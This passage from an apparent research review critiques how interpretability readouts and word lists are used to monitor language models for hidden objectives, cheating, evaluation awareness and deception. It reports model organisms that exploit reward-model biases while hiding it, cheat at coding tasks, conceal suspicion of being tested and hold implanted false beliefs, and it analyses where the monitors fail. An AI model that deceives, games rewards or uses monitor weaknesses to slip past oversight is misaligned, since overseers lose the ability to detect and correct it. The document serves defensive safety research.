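| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Zou and colleagues use 10 per cent as the chance level because there are ten positions. But a model that often answers "none" will score below 10 per cent even if it guesses whenever it names a position. Qwen named a position on 3.4 per cent of trials with random vectors, so guessing would have made it right on about 0.3 per cent of all trials, but it was right on 0.8 per cent. When the models named a position, Qwen was right about 25 per cent of the time, LLaMA about 27 per cent, and Gemma never. Random vectors therefore seem to have left some information about their position in two of the three models.

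The models named a position no more often with random vectors than with no injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what the researchers inject, and not to just any large disturbance. But the comparison favours the concepts. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors, then kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately from a large vocabulary. They did not screen the 600 random directions. They tested the concepts on new prompts, so lucky selection does not explain the high accuracy, but they were still comparing the best concepts with average random directions. Screening the random directions in the same way would make the comparison fairer. Using covariance-matched vectors would also test whether the models detect any unusual change within the directions they normally use.

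In another control, the researchers left the activations unchanged and replaced one of the ten words in the text with either the concept's name or a random word. The models picked out the replaced word on only 0.9 to 11.1 per cent of trials, and they didn't pick out the concept's name consistently more often than a random word. An out-of-place word therefore doesn't explain the main result. This control doesn't show whether the models can spot such a word, because the prompt asked about changes to their internal state.

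Unlike the shuffles in earlier sections, the shuffled-label control in this study keeps the correct answers and changes the order of the labels beside the ten words. This tests whether the models rely on a fixed link between a label and a place in the list. With shuffled labels, accuracy was still between 27 and 62 per cent. In one of these settings, LLaMA named a position on 26 of 30 prompts with no injection. Its accuracy of 35.7 per cent there shows that its answers carried some information about the position, but they were almost useless for telling whether an injection had occurred.

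### Randomised networks

A researcher can also leave the method alone and randomise the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Without a correction for multiple testing, the standard analysis found apparent brain activity. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, and demonstrates it on a randomised version of BERT, an early language model. It names four kinds of analysis that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights:

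- feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output
- probing
- sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features
- causal analyses, which intervene on parts of the network.

Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives, such as the randomised models described earlier.

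The choice of randomisation matters, because some versions can't change the result at all. Suppose a researcher applies the same random rotation Q to every activation. If a linear probe with weights w worked before, a probe with weights Qw will work equally well afterwards, because

(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h

A linear probe retrained on the rotated activations would therefore get the same accuracy, so rotation is not a useful null for it. A fixed lens would fail because its directions no longer match the activations, which makes rotation a sensible null for a lens.

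Critics often object that random networks are too easy to beat, and for some experiments this is clearly right. A network with random weights can't reliably produce the number of legs a spider has, so a swap from "spider" to "ant" would almost never produce the right new answer. Beating this control only confirms the undisputed point that the effect depends on training.

The reply is much weaker for probes, which can pick up information about the input words even from a random network. Suppose that a probe gets 85 per cent on a trained model and 78 per cent on a randomised one, and that always choosing the most common label gets 60 per cent. Of the probe's 25-point gain over that baseline, 18 points need no training of the model. Researchers therefore need to measure how easy a random network is to beat for each method. A method that explains random networks just as convincingly has a serious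 problem, but passing this test is only weak evidence for a method, because something else that the model learned could still explain its result.

Partly trained checkpoints are a harder test, but they already contain some learned structure. The Pythia model that preferred "John" was 2,000 steps into training and already had heads that copied names. In He and colleagues' work on word categories, most categories beat their controls by step 512. Comparing with a checkpoint tests only for what the model learned after that point, so it is most useful when the claim is about a particular stage of training, as in the audits in the next section.

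## Word lists used to monitor and audit models

Safety researchers often want to detect a hidden goal, deception or awareness of being tested, and no single word stands for any of these. Several studies therefore count how many words from a themed list appear in a readout. The meaning of this count depends on how the researchers chose the words, which data they had already seen, and what they compared the count with. The table gives these details for six lists used with the J-lens.

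| Words | How researchers chose them | Data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reward" and "bias" | They knew the model's hidden objective | Three kinds of ordinary prompt | A model without the objective |
| "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and variants | They knew that the model had learned to cheat | 40 coding prompts | A checkpoint without the training that led to cheating |
| 28 words for artificiality, such as "mock" | From the readouts on six prompts | The same six prompts | The same prompts with the words suppressed |
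| "fictional" and "simulation" | Both are also among the 28 | Audit transcripts and test suites | 100 common nouns |
| 46 words for evaluation, 23 for deployment | Best of 22 readouts on the test labels | Four benchmarks | One group of words against the other |
| 50 words for falsity | 15 in English, plus 35 in Chinese from a model's own reasoning | Prompts that state a false fact | True facts, or no fact |

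### A hidden objective on ordinary prompts

One audit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a model organism that pursues a hidden objective. It learned in training that reward models, which score a language model's answers as it is trained, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It exploits these biases and hides that it does so. The researchers applied the J-lens at the start of each response and checked whether "reward" and "bias" reached the top 25 in the middle layers.

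Both words appeared consistently on neutral questions (such as 17 times 23), on requests that touch one of the biases (such as a recipe for banana bread), and on questions about the model itself. Neither word appeared on any prompt for a baseline model without the objective, or in the logit lens results for the model organism.

Both models received the same prompts, so their wording can't explain the difference. A high background score for "reward" in ordinary models can't explain it either. The words appear even on arithmetic questions, so the organism's own average could not have served as the background.

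The comparison is less informative about the objective. If the organism's training also exposed it to far more text about reward models, "reward" and "bias" could reflect that exposure. A closer comparison would be with a model that learned the same facts about reward models but did not learn to exploit them.

Neel Nanda found this result very impressive because many researchers had needed a long time to discover the objective by other means. But he warned that training a model organism can make it think constantly about the narrow subject of its training, which a model with a naturally acquired goal might not do. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that an organism's interpretability depends strongly on how researchers trained it, so success on one organism doesn't reliably predict success on another.

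The researchers also knew which words to look for. On the example prompts, most of the top words were ordinary for a chatbot, such as "assistant" and "prompt", so an auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" and "bias" among them. *The Model Organism Lottery* avoids this advantage in one of its tests. A language model compares texts an organism wrote with and without steering, and has to name the organism's peculiarity without being told what it is.

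An auditor could also choose the hidden goal from a closed list. With ten equally plausible goals, a guess is right 10 per cent of the time. Asking the same organism more questions doesn't make the test of the method more convincing, because the sampling unit is the organism. An auditor who guessed would name the right goal for at least three of five separately trained organisms only about 0.9 per cent of the time.

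### Deception words across four checkpoints

In a second audit, Gurnee and colleagues studied a model organism that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. They compared four checkpoints on 40 ordinary coding prompts and made each response begin with "I". They then counted how often deception words reached the top ten at that token, summed across the middle layers.

| Checkpoint | Documents about cheating | Training that rewarded cheating | Deception words |
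|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | Almost none |
| After the documents | Yes | No | Clearly raised |
| After reinforcement learning on coding | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| After safety training | Yes | Yes, then partly corrected | Lower, but still raised |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. The documents described specific ways to cheat at coding tasks, and the words rose before any reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for cheating. The documents alone may have made the model inclined to cheat. Or they may have taught it to associate coding with the topic of cheating, as someone who has just read a book about art forgery might think of forgery in a gallery.

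The rest of the pattern fits a disposition somewhat better. The count rose after reinforcement learning, which added no new documents, and fell again after safety training. But reinforcement learning also made the model produce many examples of cheating, which could have strengthened the association with the subject. The absence of deception words on non-coding prompts fits both explanations, since the documents and the misbehaviour both concerned code.

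Half of the 40 prompts asked for code for the user's own system and showed no test that the model could cheat on. The words appeared strongly for both halves, so the readout is unlikely to be a plan to cheat on the task at hand. It could still reflect a general disposition or the subject of the prompts.

Researchers could tell these apart by training another model on documents that describe the same tricks but in which the models refuse to use them. High counts in that model would show that exposure is enough to raise the count. They could also measure how often the document-trained checkpoint actually cheats. If it almost never does, its raised count is a false alarm for anyone who uses the list to detect cheating.

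*A topic detector not a lie detector* tested a J-lens score meant to show that a model was concealing something because of guidelines on sensitive topics, such as Taiwan. Prompts about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines produced 89 per cent of the signal. The individual words "Taiwan", "Hong" and "Kong" gave inconclusive AUCs of 0.513, 0.581 and 0.446 against harmless prompts. An echo of those words is therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal, but the broader topic could.

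The study also predicted in advance that the concealment score would fall if a model were fine-tuned until it held the belief that the guidelines require, because the model would no longer be lying. Instead, the score rose to 130 per cent of its baseline on prompts relevant to the guidelines. This would happen if the score detected the subject of the guidelines rather than concealment, because the fine-tuning gave the model more text on that subject. The training may also have failed to implant the belief, in which case the model was still lying and the prediction was not properly tested.

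*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) instead keeps the subject constant, using 16 pairs of short cases in which a customer asks about eligibility. In each pair, one record shows that the customer is entitled and the other shows that the customer is not. The J-lens readout is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". One comparison uses the same deceptive framing for both records, so the framing adds the same amount to each readout and only the true answer differs. Another comparison follows the readout from the end of the question to the first word of a false answer. If the model represents the true answer but outputs the opposite, the readout should shift from "yes" to "no".

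This design tests whether the readout contains the truth that the model is denying, which is more specific than checking for words about deception. It does not control for prompt leakage, because anyone who reads the record can work out whether the customer is entitled.

### A list chosen from the prompts it was used on

Gurnee and colleagues assembled the list of 28 words while studying a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an opportunity to blackmail someone. They looked at words that reached the top 20 at any layer and position on six versions of the scenario, and kept those they judged to be unambiguous signs that the model saw it as artificial. Suppressing these words on the same six prompts made the model mention being tested much less often and misbehave in a small share of runs.

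Choosing words because they appeared in these readouts is sensible for an intervention, since there is little point in suppressing a concept that is absent. Using the same list for detection is circular, because finding the words again in the readouts they were chosen from is no evidence that the model recognised a test.

The requirement that a word appear somewhere is also very weak. If each of the six prompts has 1,000 tokens and the analyst reads 40 layers, each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would reach the top 20 about 48 times if ranks were random. Real readouts repeat the same words, so fewer would qualify, but an analyst could probably also find 28 words about money or time in the same readouts.

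The list's 28 entries come from only about 15 word families. One family, for example, supplies "experiment", "experiments", "experimental" and "experi". Hits on words from the same family are hardly independent. Broad entries such as "testing" and "scenario" might also score well on any email about software or business planning, whether or not the model represents the email as possibly fake.

One simple remedy is to choose the words on some prompts and count them on others. This works only if the new prompts come from different scenarios, because six versions of one story are nearly copies. Another is to apply the same selection rule to other themes. If 28 words about money, chosen from the same readouts, appear just as often, the count for artificiality is unremarkable. Lists matched only on word frequency would be too weak a comparison, because their words weren't selected for appearing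 in these readouts.

### Two words on new transcripts

In an appendix to the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues tested two of the 28 words, "fictional" and "simulation", on other data. They scored each position by taking the two words' average log-probability in the J-lens readout and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated nouns, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They computed this score at the start of each of Claude Opus 4.6's turns in a set of audit transcripts, about 94,000 positions.

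The labels came from a natural-language autoencoder, a decoder that describes an activation in a short text, and a language model that judged whether each description showed unspoken awareness of being tested. This method flagged 198 positions, or 0.2 per cent. The two-word score distinguished these from a sample of 594 others with an AUC of 0.853. Since the labels come from another decoder, this figure measures agreement between two methods, which could share errors.

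Three further checks do not use those labels:

- Steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test moved the score in the expected direction on all six test suites.
- Rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real use lowered the average score on all 11 suites, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.
- Twelve of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than real coding sessions, and ten scored higher than ordinary conversations.

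The rewriting test is the most useful for ruling out the task's subject as the explanation, because the task stays the same. But the rewriting removes cues visible to any reader, so a text-only baseline's score might fall too. In the third check, ordinary conversations scored at least as high as six of the 16 evaluations, so the score is far from a reliable alarm. The researchers present it as a proof of concept and note that "fictional" might also respond to a real discussion of fiction.

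### A model organism with a label for each prompt

Researchers in this area usually do not know which prompts a model recognised as tests. To label each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave any such suspicion out of its written reasoning. The symbol appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of answers when they told the model in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, and was much more common on most data sets when they told it that the interaction was one.

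They recreated the two-word score and compared it with 21 other J-lens readouts, all from a lens fitted to the original model. The best readout used an extended list and subtracted the score for deployment words, such as "customer" and "production", from the score for evaluation words, such as "exam" and "benchmark". The table shows how well each readout predicted the symbol from the activation just before the model began its reasoning, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

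| Benchmark | Two-word score, AUC | Extended difference, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 (0.640–0.712) | 0.821 (0.790–0.851) |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 (0.516–0.569) | 0.777 (0.757–0.797) |
| EvalAwareBench (prompts with added test cues) | 0.519 (0.477–0.561) | 0.657 (0.615–0.699) |
| Triggers (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.446 (0.387–0.505) | 0.516 (0.454–0.578) |
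| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The two-word score's median is close to chance. This doesn't contradict its AUC of 0.853 on Claude, because the model, texts and labels were all different. The organism responds mainly to prompts that resemble exam questions. "Fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged story such as the blackmail scenario, but they describe a multiple-choice question poorly. A word list can therefore detect one form of evaluation awareness and miss another.

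The extended list's AUC of 0.717 is probably too high. It comes from the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions, and the researchers chose both using the same labels they used to measure the AUC. A fair test would repeat both choices for every shuffle of the labels.

Results on benchmarks outside those four give some idea of how well the readout generalises, though the system prompts differed. At the same position, the extended difference had an AUC of 0.530 on MMLU and 0.566 on the question set TruthfulQA with no added system prompt. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the AUC was 0.588 on the instruction-following test IFEval. On the original four benchmarks, that announcement lowered the median to about 0.61.

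BBH also has a severe leak. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and a text-only baseline using just that first word predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, far better than the J-lens. The WildChat result is more interesting because real conversations have no such uniform format. But some users paste in exam questions, which could trigger words such as "exam" and "score" whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A text-only baseline on WildChat would measure how much of the 0.821 this explains.

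Donnelly and colleagues found that other decoders had similar trouble. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.661, below the 95th percentile of 0.692 for 12 neutral directions given the same choice of layer. The best readout from an activation oracle, which chose between "evaluation" and "deployment", reached 0.632, compared with 0.580 for the best readout from the same model without the oracle's training. The researchers concluded that none of the methods predicts the symbol reliably.

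### Words for falsity

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a word list to test whether training had changed what a model treats as true. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each false fact, using documents that assert it. They also trained a single copy to accept any fact inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted how many of 50 falsity words, and variants of them, reached the top ten of the J-lens readout. The table gives the average count per readout in the middle layers, just after the model has read the tagged fact.

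| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | Matching true fact | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | False facts used to train other copies | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | Matching true fact | 0.010 |

The comparisons are unusually good. Each false fact has a true counterpart, so the subject alone doesn't explain the original model's high count. The copies trained on one fact had a low count for their own fact but a much higher one for other copies' facts, so fine-tuning had not simply broken the lens or the list. Even with a new lens fitted to each trained model, the difference between tagged false and true facts was still at most 0.004.

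The 35 Chinese words came from the original model's reasoning, so they may suit the way that model expresses doubt. If training changed that vocabulary, the count would fall even if the model still represented the fact as false. Fitting a new lens would not fix this, because the word list would stay the same. The researchers could instead extract words from each trained model's reasoning about one set of facts and count them on another set.

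Another problem is specific to the J-lens, which scores a word by how strongly the activation favours saying it. Training a model to assert false facts makes it less likely to say "false", so a low count may show that the model has stopped objecting rather than that it believes the fact. The counts for plain false statements outside the tag suggest that this happened to some extent. They fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the models trained to accept tagged facts.

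Sutradhar and Roger compared the counts with behaviour by telling each model twice that its false fact was wrong. The original model still held the fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations. The model trained to accept tagged facts held it in 47 per cent, or 55 per cent after further reinforcement learning. The counts therefore distinguished the original model from the trained ones, but they were less reliable at predicting which individual facts a model would hold. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to hold facts with higher falsity counts (rank correlation −0.37, 95 per cent interval −0.53 to −0.16). Before reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.03 (interval −0.20 to 0.26).

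### A detector test with the rules set in advance

A comment on Nanda's review describes a test that avoids many of these choices because the commenter registered the plan beforehand. The test used a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B and an organism that sometimes follows a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. On held-out data, the J-lens detector had an AUC of 0.746. A text-only baseline that counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, reached 0.690. The difference of 0.056 was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance as the condition for success.

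In another control, the commenter removed the hints from the questions but kept the labels from the hinted versions. These prompts contain no hints to follow, so a detector that responds only to hidden hint-following should have an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.591, with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The interval excludes 0.5, although the commenter described the result as chance. The detector apparently responded to something about the questions themselves. For example, the organism might follow hints more often on difficult questions, and the readout might reflect difficulty.

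More than a third of the detector's lead over chance on the real data (0.091 of 0.246) also appeared on this control. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the AUC fell to 0.620. Removing a random passage of the same length lowered it to 0.59. The commenter took this as a sign that the signal remains without the reasoning. But 0.620 is within the interval for the control without hints, so the remaining signal may be mostly information about the questions.

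### Screening, hypotheses and false alarms

Gurnee and colleagues conclude from their two audits that the J-lens can screen models for misalignment acquired in training. In both audits, words related to the hidden property appeared on ordinary prompts where the model's behaviour did not reveal it. Nanda considers the method clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expects many false positives from using it to monitor for deception. Nanda is also unimpressed by the result on the cheating model, because that kind of misalignment is probably easy to detect anyway.

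The two positions differ mainly in how much a false alarm matters. An investigator who already has a suspicious transcript can treat "fake" in a readout as a lead and drop it if nothing else supports it. In screening, each alarm is a reason to open an investigation, so too many false alarms make the tool unusable.

An experiment with an automated investigator fits the more modest use. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 six transcripts, 18 claims about what the model in them was thinking, and a tool that returned the top 25 J-lens words at any position. A judge scored the investigator's answer on each claim out of ten, with five points for correctness and five for evidence. On four of the six transcripts, the investigator did about as well with J-lens words as with descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder.

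On a transcript about cheating for reward, the investigator averaged 4.5 with J-lens words and 10.0 with the descriptions. Readouts such as "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" were too vague to settle one of the claims. If the judge gives all or none of the five points for correctness, guessing at random on yes/no claims would earn 2.5 on average before any points for evidence. The true answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder, so the comparison favours the autoencoder. The three conditions differed only in which readout the tool returned, so they don't show how well the investigator would have done with the transcripts alone.

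Screening is harder when the hidden property is rare. Let p be the share of transcripts with the property, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of the others that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are real = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The table applies this to 100,000 transcripts and a detector that catches 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

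| Transcripts with the property | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The detector and its AUC are the same in every row. Studies with similar numbers of positive and negative examples resemble the first row, while monitoring of ordinary use is probably closer to the last. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, this detector would need an AUC of about 0.96, higher than any of the word lists achieved.

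For Claude Opus 4.6, suppose the two-word score has its AUC of 0.853 on all 94,000 positions, the same assumption about the distributions holds, and the 198 labels are correct. A threshold that catches half of the 198 would also flag about 6,500 other positions, so 1.5 per cent of the alarms would be real. A stricter threshold that flags 1 per cent of the other positions would catch about 40 of the 198 and produce about 940 false alarms.

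A second check can help if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the last row of the table, passing every alarm to a second detector with the same error rates would leave 64 real alarms and about 250 false ones, so 20 per cent would be real. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a language model to filter out cases such as real discussions of fiction. A second word list would probably help less, because a transcript about fraud could raise both "fake" and "trick" even if the model is being honest.

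Researchers would need to know the false alarm rate accurately to use any of these lists for screening. If a baseline model had no hits on 40 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 independent transcripts with no hits, drawn from the kind of traffic that the monitor will screen.
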